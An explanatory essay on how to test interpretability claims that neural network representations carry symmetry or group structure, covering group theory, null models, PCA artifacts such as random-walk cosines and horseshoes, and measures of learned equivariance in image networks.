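# Testing Claims of Symmetry and Group Structure in Neural Network Representations

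## What a claim of symmetry says and what it takes to test one

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, turns each word of its input into a long list of numbers. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reported that the lists for the seven days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order, and that two such models use the circle to solve problems such as which day comes two days after Monday. If that is right, moving one day later is the same turn around the circle from any day, and seven such turns return to the starting day.

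Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what goes on inside trained networks, have made many claims of this type, such as that networks represent numbers on a helix, stars on a sphere, and permutations as matrices. A true claim is very useful because symmetry allows a shorter description. For example, anyone who knows the turn for one day can work out the turn for any number of days. But false claims are easy to make. A few points in a space of thousands of dimensions can be projected in many ways, some of which will look like a ring, and smooth data can produce circles and waves with no symmetry behind them. Testing such a claim starts with stating the symmetry exactly, in the language of group theory.

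### Groups, actions and cosets

A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Combining any two gives an operation in the set, one operation (the identity) changes nothing, and every operation has an inverse that cancels it. When combining three in a row, starting with the first two or the last two gives the same result. For example, the twelve calendar shifts "go forward k months", with k from 0 to 11, form a group. Going forward five months and then nine more leads to the same calendar month as going forward two, and a shift of seven undoes a shift of five. This is the cyclic group of order 12. It is abelian, meaning that any two shifts give the same result whichever comes first.

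A group action is a rule by which each element of a group moves the members of a set, in a way that is consistent with how the elements combine. For example, shifts form a group that acts on the set of months, and the shift of three moves November to February. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) uses this action. Only one shift takes any given month to any other, so choosing a starting month matches months and shifts one to one. Points on a sphere cannot be matched to rotations this way, because many different rotations carry one point to another.

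The order in which rearrangements are applied begins to matter with three objects in a row, A B C. Let s swap the first two places and t the last two. Doing s and then t turns ABC into BAC and then BCA, while doing t and then s gives ACB and then CAB. The six possible rearrangements form the smallest non-abelian group.

A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, such as the calendar shifts of 0, 3, 6 and 9 months. Adding one fixed shift to all its members gives a coset, so adding 1 gives the coset 1, 4, 7 and 10. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) explains that all cosets of a subgroup are the same size and different cosets never overlap, so they divide the group into equal blocks. A non-abelian group can be divided in two ways. The identity and s, the two rearrangements that leave the last place alone, form a subgroup. Applying one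 of these first and another rearrangement second gives the left cosets, which group the six rearrangements by where C ends up. Applying them second gives the right cosets, which group the six by which object ends up in the last place.

### Group representations, irreps and Fourier waves

A group representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each element g of a group so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements: ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h), where gh means h first and then g. (Machine-learning researchers also use "representation" in a different sense, for whatever a network holds internally.) For the three objects, let ρ(s) turn the column of numbers (x, y, z) into (y, x, z) and let ρ(t) turn it into (x, z, y). Both ρ(s) and ρ(t) are 3×3 matrices of zeros and ones. Applying ρ(s) and then ρ(t) gives (y, z, x), just as s and then t gave BCA.

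This group representation splits into two smaller ones. Stander and colleagues point to the columns with three equal entries, which form a line and which no rearrangement changes. The other part is the plane of columns whose entries add up to zero, which the matrices also map to itself. On this plane they act as the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle: rotations by 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and three reflections. No line in the plane is mapped to itself by all six, so the plane does not split further. A group representation that does not split is called irreducible, or an irrep for short.

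The line also gives an irrep, the trivial one, which assigns the number 1 to every element. The only other irrep of this group assigns +1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to those made of an odd number. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) quotes a theorem that provides a check. Over the complex numbers, the squares of the irreps' dimensions add up to the number of group elements, here 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. Every group representation of a finite group is a combination of that group's irreps.

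For the calendar, the irreps are waves. Complex matrices that commute share an eigenvector, so over the complex numbers every irrep of an abelian group is one-dimensional, and each irrep represents a shift by a single number. Let z be the number for a shift of one month. A shift of m months then gets z^m, and since a shift of twelve months changes nothing, z^12 = 1. The twelve solutions are z = e^(2πik/12) for k from 0 to 11, which give z^m = cos(2πkm/12) + i sin(2πkm/12). As m runs through the year, this is a wave with k full cycles, the kind used in ordinary Fourier analysis.

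Over the real numbers, for k from 1 to 5, the waves for k and 12 − k combine into one irrep of 2×2 matrices that rotate a plane by 30k degrees per month. The case k = 0 is the trivial irrep, and k = 6 alternates between +1 and −1. In a network, a pair of directions that follow the cosine and sine of such a rotation angle is a Fourier feature.

A group Fourier transform takes a function that gives each group element a number and measures how much of each irrep the function contains. For an irrep ρ, it adds up the matrices ρ(g), each weighted by the function's value at g. An inverse formula rebuilds the function from the sums for all the irreps. For example, the transform turns twelve monthly values into the strengths and positions of waves. If the function instead gives a value to each of the six rearrangements of three objects, the transform produces a constant part, an even-odd part and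 a 2×2 matrix, for a total of six numbers.

The group Fourier transform loses no information, and every function on the group has one, even random noise. Only concentration, where a few irreps account for nearly all of the function, can be evidence of structure. Even concentration can be interpreted in more than one way. For example, the function that is 1 when C ends up last and 0 otherwise just indicates membership in a coset, yet its transform contains only the constant and the two-dimensional irrep, with no even–odd part.

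### What researchers measure inside a network

A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally for a given input. At one layer of a large model, they form a vector with thousands of entries, too many to picture directly, so researchers commonly plot activations along their principal components. The first principal component is the direction in which a set of activations varies most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. Averaging the activations for each day of the week gives seven vectors, which span at most six dimensions around their common mean, so there are at most 15 pairs of components to plot.

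A network is equivariant to a group if transforming an input by any element g of the group multiplies the activations by the matching matrix ρ(g). In symbols, f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x) for every g and x, where x is the input, gx is the transformed input and f(x) is the activations. Invariance is the special case f(gx) = f(x), where the activations do not change. Engineers can build equivariance into a network's architecture. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this built-in equivariance from the kind a network acquires in training. Only the acquired kind is a discovery about what the network learned.

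The formula is easy to satisfy when there are few items. The activation vectors of the twelve months are nearly always linearly independent, since they lie in a space with thousands of dimensions. When they are, some matrix sends each month to the next, with December going to January, and its twelfth power leaves every month in place. Such a matrix also exists for any other ordering of the months. Equivariance across a dozen items is therefore no evidence of symmetry unless the matrices are also required to act within a small space such as a plane, to preserve lengths and angles, or to predict activations they were not fitted to. The matrices can preserve lengths and angles exactly when the Gram matrix, the table of inner products between the activation vectors of all pairs of items, stays the same after both months in every pair are shifted by the same amount.

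A probe is a simple model, often a linear one, that a researcher trains to read a quantity from activations and then scores on inputs not used in training. For the weekday circle, it might have two outputs, the cosine and sine of the day's angle. A good score means that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists studies in which probes scored well even on randomised networks.

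Activation patching is an intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its activations with those from another input or with values computed from a fitted shape, and lets the computation continue. If the network uses a circle to represent the days of the week, replacing Monday's position on it with Tuesday's should move the answer to a question about Monday by one day.

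A patch can have no effect even when the network uses the patched component, because networks often hold spare copies of the same information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Switching off either node alone changes nothing, though both feed the output. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 does change the output, which reveals A's role. A patch that changes the output can also mislead, because replacing part of the activations may trigger a pathway that the network does not normally use.

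### Four kinds of claim

"The weekdays form a circle in the model" can mean several things, and an observation that refutes one of them may not refute the others.

The geometric claim is that the activations for the seven days lie near a circle, in order. It fails if, on prompts not used to choose the projection, the days are out of order or the distances between them don't fit a circle. The claim also covers only the measured points. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) stresses that a smooth curve through seven points is interpolation. Showing that anything meaningful lies between Monday and Tuesday requires separate evidence.

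An algebraic claim is about how transformations combine. To test one, we can fit a matrix for steps of one day and, separately, a matrix for steps of two days. If the square of the one-day matrix differs from the two-day matrix by more than noise explains, the claim is false. The shape the points form neither proves nor disproves such a claim. Six points at the corners of a regular hexagon fit the cyclic group of order 6, which rotates them. They fit the group of rearrangements of three objects equally well, because the rotations by multiples of 120 degrees and the three reflections that fix no corner combine in the same way as those rearrangements. And if seven days lie on a circle, stretching it into an ellipse doesn't change how the steps between them combine.

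The causal claim is that the network uses the structure to compute its output. This does not follow from the other two claims. Gupta and colleagues note that a model can represent a cyclic concept on a circle without using that circle for the computation. If a model does use a circle to compute with days of the week, rotating the activations by three sevenths of a turn should move its answer by three days. If the answer doesn't change, or if an equally large push in a random direction changes it just as much, that is evidence against the claim, though one failed patch does not refute it, given the problem of spare copies.

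Universality claims cover many networks. In the strong form that Chughtai and colleagues define, all models trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a computation). A single network that starts from a different random seed and solves the same task with different irreps refutes this form. Their weak form requires only common underlying principles and lets the details vary, so it is much harder to refute. Researchers can test it if they list the permitted variants in advance, because a network that solves the task by an unlisted method is then evidence against it.

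### Null models and what they rule out

A null model is a procedure that generates data without the claimed structure, so that researchers can compare their observed score with the score they would expect if the structure were absent. The dead salmon in the 2025 title refers to a 2009 study that shows why this comparison matters. Researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations, then ran a standard analysis of the time. The analysis, which made very many comparisons without correcting for their number, identified brain regions as predicting the emotions in the photographs.

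To get a p-value from a null model, one runs the whole analysis on the real data and on B sets of null data. The p-value is (1 + the number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1). If two out of 100 null sets match or beat the real score, p is 3/101, or about 0.03. When the null model is true, a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs at most 5% of the time. The p-value is not the probability that the claim is false.

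For the weekdays, the obvious null is a label shuffle, which reassigns the names of the days at random and repeats the analysis. There are 5,040 ways to assign the seven names to seven points around a centre, and 14 of them follow the calendar (seven starting days, two directions), so a random assignment gives calendar order one time in 360. A researcher who searches all 15 pairs of principal components for one in calendar order has up to a 15 in 360 chance, about 4%, of finding one by luck, so the shuffled runs must repeat the search too. With the four seasons, a single plot comes out in the right order by chance one time in three.

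Beating a null in which the day names are shuffled shows only that the names and activations are related. A network that placed neighbouring days close together could also beat that null without having any group structure. A test of symmetry needs a null that keeps neighbouring days close together but has no group structure.

So the choice of null determines which claim is being tested. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses two nulls. To test whether a classifier can read a category from the activations, it shuffles the category labels and leaves the activations unchanged. To test whether the geometry carries over between eight conditions, it scrambles the coordinates of the activation vectors separately in each condition, which keeps every number but destroys the alignment between conditions.

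A badly matched null can make a test worthless. For example, applying the same random rotation to all activations is a reasonable null for claims about particular directions, but not for a circularity score based on distances. The rotation preserves every distance, so the score is the same on every draw and p equals 1, however closely the activations form a circle.

Networks with random weights are a tougher null for probes than random guessing. In one experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, linear probes used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. At every layer they beat random guessing by a wide margin. No layer clearly beat 100 copies of the network with random weights, though the later layers did slightly better. A probe can therefore read sentiment from an untrained network nearly as well as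 from the trained one, presumably because even random layers keep different words distinguishable.

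## Circles and waves that appear without any symmetry

A random walk, in which each point is the previous one plus a random step, is the simplest null model that keeps neighbouring points similar but has no group structure. Principal component analysis (PCA) turns such walks into smooth, regular curves that are easy to mistake for evidence of group structure.

### Why PCA turns a random walk into cosines

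Researchers sometimes plot the path of a network's parameters during training along its first two principal components, which tend to hold most of the variance. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) works out how the same plot would look for a random walk, which has no preferred direction. The argument below is the paper's, slightly rearranged.

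The walk follows the rule x_t = x_{t−1} + ξ_t, where the steps ξ_t are independent and have mean zero. If the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps, any two steps are nearly perpendicular. If the steps are also scaled to length 1, then by the Pythagorean theorem the squared distance between two points k steps apart is about k.

PCA depends only on these distances, which determine the Gram matrix G of the n positions, measured from their mean. Each eigenvector of G lists the points' coordinates along one principal component, up to scale, and its eigenvalue gives the variance along that component. G can be inverted only on lists of numbers that sum to zero, and its inverse there, L, is simpler than G. L takes a list u and returns 2u_t − u_{t−1} − u_{t+1} at every point except the two ends, where it returns the end value minus its only neighbour's value.

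Applying L to a cosine only rescales it. If u_t = cos(ωt), then u_{t−1} + u_{t+1} = 2 cos(ω) u_t, so Lu = (2 − 2 cos ω)u. The condition at the two ends allows only the frequencies ω = πk/n, with k from 1 to n − 1. Component k is therefore a cosine that completes k half-cycles over the walk, and the variance along it is 1/(2 − 2 cos(πk/n)).

For a long walk, component k accounts for about 6/(π²k²) of the total variance. The first component accounts for 61%, the second for 15% and the third for 7%, and the first twelve together account for 95%. Every step of this walk goes in a new direction, even though variance this concentrated is usually a sign that the data lie close to a low-dimensional shape.

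A plot of one cosine against another is a Lissajous curve. Plotting the first component against the second gives an arch, and plotting the first against the third gives an S. Plotting the second against the third gives a curve that crosses itself, with the middle two-thirds of the walk forming a closed loop. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the projections closely matched the predicted curves. The result doesn't depend on the details of the steps, as long as they have mean zero and finite variance and spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. It also holds if the walk has momentum. With a steady drift, the first component captures the drift and the rest behave as before. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained a linear image classifier and a large image network, ResNet-50, the variances along the principal components resembled those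 of a random walk with drift.

A bend in such a plot can still be meaningful if evidence from outside the PCA supports it. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used PCA to follow small transformers as they learned to solve regression problems, and warned that PCA of time series needs care. They compared the transformers' paths with two methods of solving the problems: ridge regression, which is general, and a method that relies on having memorised the training problems. They left both methods out of the PCA and projected them into the plot afterwards. With an intermediate number of training problems, the paths bent towards ridge regression on their way to the memorising method, and the error on unfamiliar problems fell and then rose again. A random walk would explain the bend, but not why it was towards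 ridge regression or why the error rose again after falling.

### Phantom oscillations and the horseshoe

PCA also produces waves from smooth data that are not random walks. Shinn (2023) called these waves phantom oscillations. In a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) explain that they appear when PCA is applied to brief signals that vary smoothly in time or space, or that start at slightly different moments. The effect has long been known in photographs, where neighbouring pixels tend to be alike and the principal components are close to Fourier waves.

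*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* examines in an appendix what PCA finds when neurons' responses start at different times. Suppose all the neurons respond with the same bump z(t), each at its own strength a_i. The experimenters recorded the neurons in different sessions, so neuron i's bump comes early by a small time τ_i. Its response is a_i z(t + τ_i), which is approximately a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t). Without the shifts, PCA would find one component, the bump itself. With them, it also finds the bump's slope, which is positive on one side and negative on the other, so it looks like one cycle of a wave. Larger shifts add the second derivative, which has one more swing.

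In phantom oscillations, each component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more of the variance, as Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) describe in *From Neurons to Neutrons*. They had to rule out phantom oscillations as an explanation for their own result. They had trained a network to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons, and the network's vectors for these numbers lay along a helix. One of their arguments is that the network keeps most of its accuracy when it uses only the leading components. This is weak evidence, because the leading components of any smooth curve capture most of its variation. A better argument is that the vectors separate even proton numbers from odd ones, since smoothness can't produce a feature that flips from each number to the next. They also fitted a helix to the vectors and changed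 its parameters. Lengthening the helix moved the predictions by a constant amount, so the network's output does depend on the shape.

PCA also finds waves in data that does have a symmetry. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) analyses physical systems on a regular grid, where the statistics stay the same under any shift along the grid. The principal components of these systems are Fourier waves. Finding waves therefore doesn't help to decide whether the data has a symmetry.

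The arch in the plot of the first two components is called the horseshoe effect. Ecologists know it from plots of sites along a gradient, such as from dry ground to wet. For a random walk, it follows from the identity cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, which makes the second component a quadratic function of the first. The points therefore lie on part of a parabola, and each point's horizontal position determines its height. It is a mistake to interpret the second axis as a separate property that is high at both ends and low in the middle.

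The bend appears because distances grow too slowly for the points to lie on a straight line. On a straight line, points four steps apart are four times as far from each other as neighbours are. On a random walk they are only twice as far apart, because their squared distance is only four times as large. Many kinds of items probably behave like this, because two items that are already very different can't become much more different.

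### An open arc against a closed ring

With seven weekdays, an arch is enough to pass a label shuffle, because any plot that shows the days in calendar order gets a p-value of 1/360, or about 0.003. Suppose the days are a random walk, where each day's vector is the previous day's plus a random step and nothing brings Sunday back towards Monday. The formulas above put 63% of the variance on the first component and 17% on the second. The seven days still appear in calendar order around the centre of the plot, so the shuffle gives p = 0.003 even though the walk doesn't form a loop. The gap between Sunday and Monday distinguishes this arc from an even circle, since it spans 129 degrees instead of 51.

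The difference therefore comes from the ends, and the twelve months show how joining them affects PCA. Linking each month to the next gives an open chain, and adding a link from December to January makes it a closed ring. The Laplacian of such a graph is the matrix with each item's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for every linked pair. For the open chain, it is the matrix L from the random walk. For the closed ring, it belongs to a closed random walk, which must return to its starting point, as Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein remark in a footnote. In both cases, the variances along the principal components are the reciprocals of the Laplacian's eigenvalues.

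| Twelve months | Closed ring | Open chain |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest non-zero Laplacian eigenvalues | 0.27, 0.27, 1, 1 | 0.07, 0.27, 0.59, 1 |
| Share of variance, first four components | 31%, 31%, 8%, 8% | 62%, 16%, 7%, 4% |
| December–January distance, relative to other neighbours | 1 | 3.3 |

The ring's eigenvalues come in pairs because of its symmetry. Rotating the ring by three months turns the slowest cosine into a sine of the same frequency, and rotation can't change an eigenvalue, so the two waves share one. Each such pair of waves spans a two-dimensional real irrep of the cyclic group. The chain's only symmetry is reversal, whose irreps are all one-dimensional, so nothing forces its eigenvalues to match. A single value is weak evidence for either shape, since 0.27 appears in both columns. Variances that come in equal pairs, and a gap between December and January no wider than the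 others, are better evidence of a ring.

Both tests need care with real data. Noise makes the two variances in a pair unequal, and because PCA sorts components by variance, the larger one always comes first, which makes the difference look systematic. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein saw the same effect in simulations of a random walk strongly pulled towards the origin, where all the variances should have been equal. A fair comparison uses simulated rings with the same amount of noise. Pairs can also appear without a ring. Twelve points equally far from one another have eleven equal variances, so the first pair is evidence of a ring only if the next components have clearly smaller variances. A ring stretched into an ellipse fails the pairing test even though the steps around it still combine as calendar shifts do.

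The closed random walk passes both tests, although its steps are random apart from the requirement to return to the start. It is a true positive for the geometric claim, because its distances stay the same when all the months move along by one. A network could likewise form a ring merely because December and January are as similar as any other neighbouring months, whether or not it computes with the ring.

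### Linear maps that exist for every group

Fitting a matrix that maps each month's vector to the next month's does not test for symmetry, because such a matrix exists for any ordering of twelve linearly independent vectors. Matrices fitted this way for the elements of any group also multiply as those elements do.

Stack the activation vectors of n items as the rows of a matrix A, and let P be the matrix of any permutation of the rows. If the rows are linearly independent, there is a matrix A⁺ with AA⁺ = I. Define M_P = A⁺PA. Then AM_P = PA, so M_P sends every item exactly where the permutation sends it. For two permutations P and Q, M_P M_Q = A⁺PAA⁺QA = A⁺PQA, which is the matrix for PQ. The fitted matrices therefore combine exactly as the permutations do. With twelve months this works for all 479,001,600 permutations, and hence for every group that acts on the months. The fit is perfect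 each time and contains no information about the network. (Maps more flexible than linear ones can fit even when the vectors are not independent.)

The claim is more substantive if the maps must also preserve lengths and angles, because the group must then leave the Gram matrix G unchanged, meaning that PGPᵀ = G for the permutation matrix P of every group element.

Real activations never satisfy this exactly, so it helps to have a score for how close they come. Replace each inner product G_ij by its average over the group, Ḡ_ij, which is the mean of G_{g(i)g(j)} over all elements g. For calendar shifts, this averages the inner products of all pairs of months with the same separation. The group-averaging R² is then

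R² = 1 − Σ(G_ij − Ḡ_ij)² / Σ(G_ij − m)²,

where both sums run over pairs of different items and m is the mean inner product of those pairs. It equals 1 if the inner products are fully symmetric under the group, and 0 if averaging over the group explains none of their variation. The squared lengths on the diagonal of G need a separate check. Including them in the sums would push up the score for any set of vectors of similar length, whatever the group. The averaging works in the same way for larger groups, such as those that act on musical chords.

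An R² between 0 and 1 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Twelve months form 66 pairs with six possible separations, so if the inner products were independent random numbers, the expected score for calendar shifts would be (6 − 1)/(66 − 1), or about 0.08. The closed ring scores 1, and the open chain, which has no cyclic symmetry, scores 0.41. A paper that reported 0.41 and a shuffled baseline of 0.08 could therefore be describing an open chain. The baseline also depends on the group. For the two-element group that swaps each month with the one six months later, averaging merges so few inner products that random numbers would score 0.54.

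### What survives stricter nulls

Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, shows how much the choice of null can matter. The study is about scGPT and Geneformer, two networks trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells, which represent each gene as a vector. An AI system built on OpenAI's Codex 5.3 proposed and tested 141 hypotheses about the geometry of these vectors, such as that they form loops or that distances reveal which genes regulate each other. It used nulls of increasing strictness:

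- shuffle the coordinates of each gene's vector separately;
- shuffle the labels that mark which pairs of genes are in a regulatory relationship;
- link each gene to its nearest neighbours, then rewire the links at random while keeping the number of links per gene;
- shuffle the regulatory labels only among pairs with similar numbers of links and similar co-expression, meaning how closely the two genes' activity varies together across cells;
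- require the score to beat the highest of the 95th percentiles of all the nulls.

Of the 141 hypotheses, about 70 gave clearly negative results and 30 gave inconclusive ones. Around 40 gave results in the predicted direction. Roughly 27 of these passed the test against the main null chosen for them, and fewer than 15 met the strictest requirement. If all 141 had been false and each had been tested once at the 5% level, about seven would have passed by chance. The observed 27 is well above that, but a few may be false positives.

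Even large effects could fail against null models. Kendiukhov measured many effects as gains in AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random regulatory pair above a random non-regulatory one. One family of hypotheses, about the curvature of links between gene neighbourhoods, gained 0.079 on average and was positive in all 24 tests, but it failed against its nulls in all six combinations of tissue and data split. A distance based on how easily genes can be reached from one another through their neighbours gained 0.017. Against the null matched for co-expression, the gain shrank to 0.008 and was no longer significant in two of three tissue datasets. Much of the network's apparent knowledge of regulation comes from placing genes that are active together close together. Under the strictest requirement, the remaining signal was mostly in immune tissue. Kendiukhov suggests that immune regulation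 may be more modular, or that the databases used as ground truth may cover it better.

The loops are the result closest to a claim about circles. Kendiukhov used persistent homology, a method that links points within a growing distance of each other and records which loops stay open over a wide range of distances. Compared with shuffled coordinates, scGPT had significantly more loop structure in 11 of 12 layers for one lung dataset, and in all 12 for immune tissue and a second lung dataset. Compared with randomly rewired links, none of 24 tests was significant. Kendiukhov concludes that the loops depend on exactly which genes are neighbours. But the second comparison is hard to interpret, because random rewiring breaks up the tight clusters of mutual neighbours that would otherwise fill loops in, so the rewired graphs probably have many loops of their own. A stricter null is better only if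 it removes the claimed structure and keeps the innocent explanation, and this one may add loops.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* uses a dimension-permutation null, closely related to the coordinate shuffle, to test whether, for example, the direction that separates two contexts is the same whatever the response and the reward. The null shuffles coordinates separately in each of eight conditions. All the trials in a condition share one permutation, which preserves the distances between them. The analysis then repeats every later step, including the search over 24 ways of pairing conditions for the one with the most parallel directions.

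This null suits a question about parallel directions but not the weekday circle. Permuting the coordinates separately for each day removes nearly all relation among the seven vectors, so any sequence with similar neighbours would beat the null, whether it forms an arc or a ring. It also scatters coordinates that are large on every day, a change unrelated to cycles. A better null for the weekdays would keep the six observed distances between consecutive days, from Monday to Sunday, and draw the directions of the steps at random. Calendar order would then be common in the null data, and the circle's p-value would depend on whether the sequence closes into a loop.

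### Fixing the test in advance

Even with a good null, a researcher can still choose the layer, the projection and the score after seeing the data. Preregistration prevents this by setting out the hypothesis, the analysis and the criterion for success in writing beforehand. In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, Richards (2026) preregistered a test of a geometric claim about Gemma 2 2B, a small language model.

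Holonomy is the net rotation of a set of directions after it is carried around a closed loop without being turned along the way. It is zero on a flat sheet and grows with the area inside the loop on a sphere, so the rotation per unit of area measures curvature. Richards measured holonomy on tiny loops in the activations of layer 12, defining lengths and angles by how small movements there change layer 13. Each loop lay in a plane spanned by two feature directions from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each activation vector into a few active features out of thousands. The prediction was that curvature concentrates where meaning does, so planes spanned by two active features should have more holonomy than control planes spanned by one active and one inactive feature.

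Before looking at the measurements, Richards fixed the design and set a threshold of a 25% difference, or 0.223 on a logarithmic scale. A 95% confidence interval entirely above the threshold would corroborate the prediction, one entirely below would falsify it, and one that straddled the threshold would be inconclusive. If the planes could not be matched for size, the result would be undefined.

At 390 points in the activation space, the planes with two active features had about a quarter less holonomy than the controls (a difference of −0.294 on the logarithmic scale, with an interval from −0.440 to −0.149). By the rule, the prediction was falsified, and the effect went in the opposite direction. But the reduction could be as small as 14%, so the reversal doesn't clearly reach the 25% mark. A planned comparison that included planes with random directions was left undefined because their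 sizes overlapped too little with those of the other planes. Without the rules, it would have been easy to report the reversal as a finding that meaning makes the space flatter, or to extrapolate in order to include the random planes.

For the weekday circle, a researcher could similarly fix the layer, the prompts, the pair of components, the limit on the closing gap and the null. But preregistration can't repair a design that mixes up two causes. Richards chose the most strongly active pair of features for each test plane, so the result may reflect strength of activation rather than meaning. The controls also contained one active feature each. In a check added after the main analysis, distortion of the directions by the loops accounted for about 40% of the variation in the difference between the two types of plane, so the instrument may partly have been measuring something other than curvature.

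## Measuring equivariance in image networks

A researcher can rotate a photograph by 90 degrees, run the network again and compare the two sets of activations. Photographs, unlike weekdays, are numerous enough that a researcher can fit a map between these activations on some of them and test it on the rest. In the formula f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x), nobody knows in advance which matrix ρ(g) should act on the activations. Researchers have fitted this matrix, assumed it, or looked for measures that don't require it.

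### Fitting the map

In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) tried to fit a matrix A and a vector b for each transformation g so that f(gx) ≈ A f(x) + b for every image x, where f(x) is the network's activations on x. If the activations determine the image, some map from f(x) to f(gx) always exists, because one could reconstruct the image, transform it and run the network again. A claim of equivariance is therefore informative only if the map is simple and the same for all images.

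Even a linear map can be flexible enough to overfit. Lenc and Vedaldi first tested HOG features, which are hand-designed and count edge directions in each cell of a grid over the image. Predicting a 5 × 5 block of cells from a 9 × 9 block took about a million coefficients, and they had only 1,000 training images, so ordinary least squares overfitted badly. The best results came from letting each output feature depend on only five input features, which left 0.2% of the coefficients non-zero. Rotating an image by 180 degrees only reorders its HOG features, and this sparse map recovered the reordering exactly, while the less restricted fits did not.

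They then tested AlexNet, a convolutional neural network (CNN) that classifies photographs. A CNN's convolutional layers slide small filters across the image, and each filter produces a channel, a map of where its pattern occurs. Geometry limits the fit further here, because the features at one place in a rotated image should depend only on a small patch around the corresponding place in the original. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore moved the features at each location to their new position and fitted one small bank of filters, applied identically everywhere. These filters could mix channels but could combine features only from nearby locations.

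To score a layer, they gave AlexNet transformed images, inserted a fitted map at that layer to undo the transformation, and let the remaining layers classify the result. On untransformed images, AlexNet's top answer was wrong 43% of the time.

| Map inserted at | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | 90° rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 44% | 75% | 75% |
| Layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 44% |
| Layer 2 | 45% | 46% | 46% |
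| Layer 3 | 45% | 46% | 47% |
| Layer 4 | 44% | 48% | 49% |
| Layer 5 | 44% | 51% | 53% |

The first layer passed the equivariance test for horizontal flips, vertical flips and rotations, but later layers did gradually worse on the last two. Horizontal flips needed no map because AlexNet was already nearly invariant to them. In layer 5, 255 of the 256 channels were approximately invariant to horizontal flips, but only 47 were invariant to vertical flips and 56 to rotation. The difference probably comes from the photographs, since a street scene still looks normal when mirrored but not when upside down.

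Results for the deeper layers are harder to interpret. From layer 3 on, maps trained for classification gave lower classification error than maps trained to reproduce the features, even though they matched the features less closely. A low error may therefore be partly due to the map acting as an extra trained layer that repairs the classification. Lenc and Vedaldi also fitted each transformation separately and did not check whether applying the quarter-turn map four times returns the original features. Their results support equivariance to single transformations, but a claim about group structure would need that check.

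### Families of rotated neurons

Sometimes the map is simple enough to find by looking at individual neurons. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described families of neurons in InceptionV1, another CNN trained on photographs, that detect transformed copies of one pattern. In one family, ten neurons each detect curves in a different orientation. Rotating the image by a tenth of a turn roughly shifts each neuron's activity to the next, so the cyclic group of order 10 acts by permuting the neurons. Other families detect a pattern at different sizes or in different hues, and mirrored pairs are common in the middle layers, such as detectors for dog snouts pointing left and right.

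One family, the colour-contrast neurons, combines rotation with changes of hue. Each neuron detects one hue on one side of an edge and the opposite hue on the other. Rotating this pattern by 180 degrees has the same effect as moving both hues halfway around the colour wheel, so the family has fewer distinct members than there are combinations of hue and orientation.

Olah and colleagues had three kinds of evidence. First, when they rotated images that activated one curve detector, the other curve detectors fired as expected. Second, the weights that feed such neurons from the previous layer rotate too, so the resemblance extends to how the network computes the features. Third, they trained a new network and forced half of its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. It learned counterparts of several InceptionV1 families, including detectors for curves, boundaries and fur. This tested a real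 prediction, since the network could have learned other features. But it classified images very poorly, and the researchers judged the matches by eye.

Olah and colleagues found the families by searching through neurons by hand. It is hard to say how much of a layer the families explain without a count of how many near-matches a similar search would find among unrelated neurons. They acknowledge that some families have missing members, some neurons have small exceptions, and some variations, such as long and short snouts, do not form a group.

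### The Lie derivative

It is impractical to fit maps or inspect neurons for hundreds of networks. In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) instead assumed how the output should transform and measured the error for very small transformations.

Write ρ₁(t) for a rotation of the input by an angle t and ρ₂(t) for the matching change of the output. Equivariance means that f(ρ₁(t)x) = ρ₂(t)f(x). Undoing the output change on both sides gives ρ₂(t)⁻¹f(ρ₁(t)x) = f(x). The right side does not contain t, so for an equivariant network the left side must stay constant as t grows. The Lie derivative is its rate of change at t = 0:

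Lf(x) = d/dt [ρ₂(t)⁻¹ f(ρ₁(t)x)] at t = 0.

If Lf(x) is zero for every input, the network is equivariant to all rotations, because any rotation is a sequence of tiny ones. This test doesn't cover reflections, since no sequence of small rotations produces one. The local equivariance error, or LEE, is the squared length of Lf(x), divided by the number of outputs and averaged over the data.

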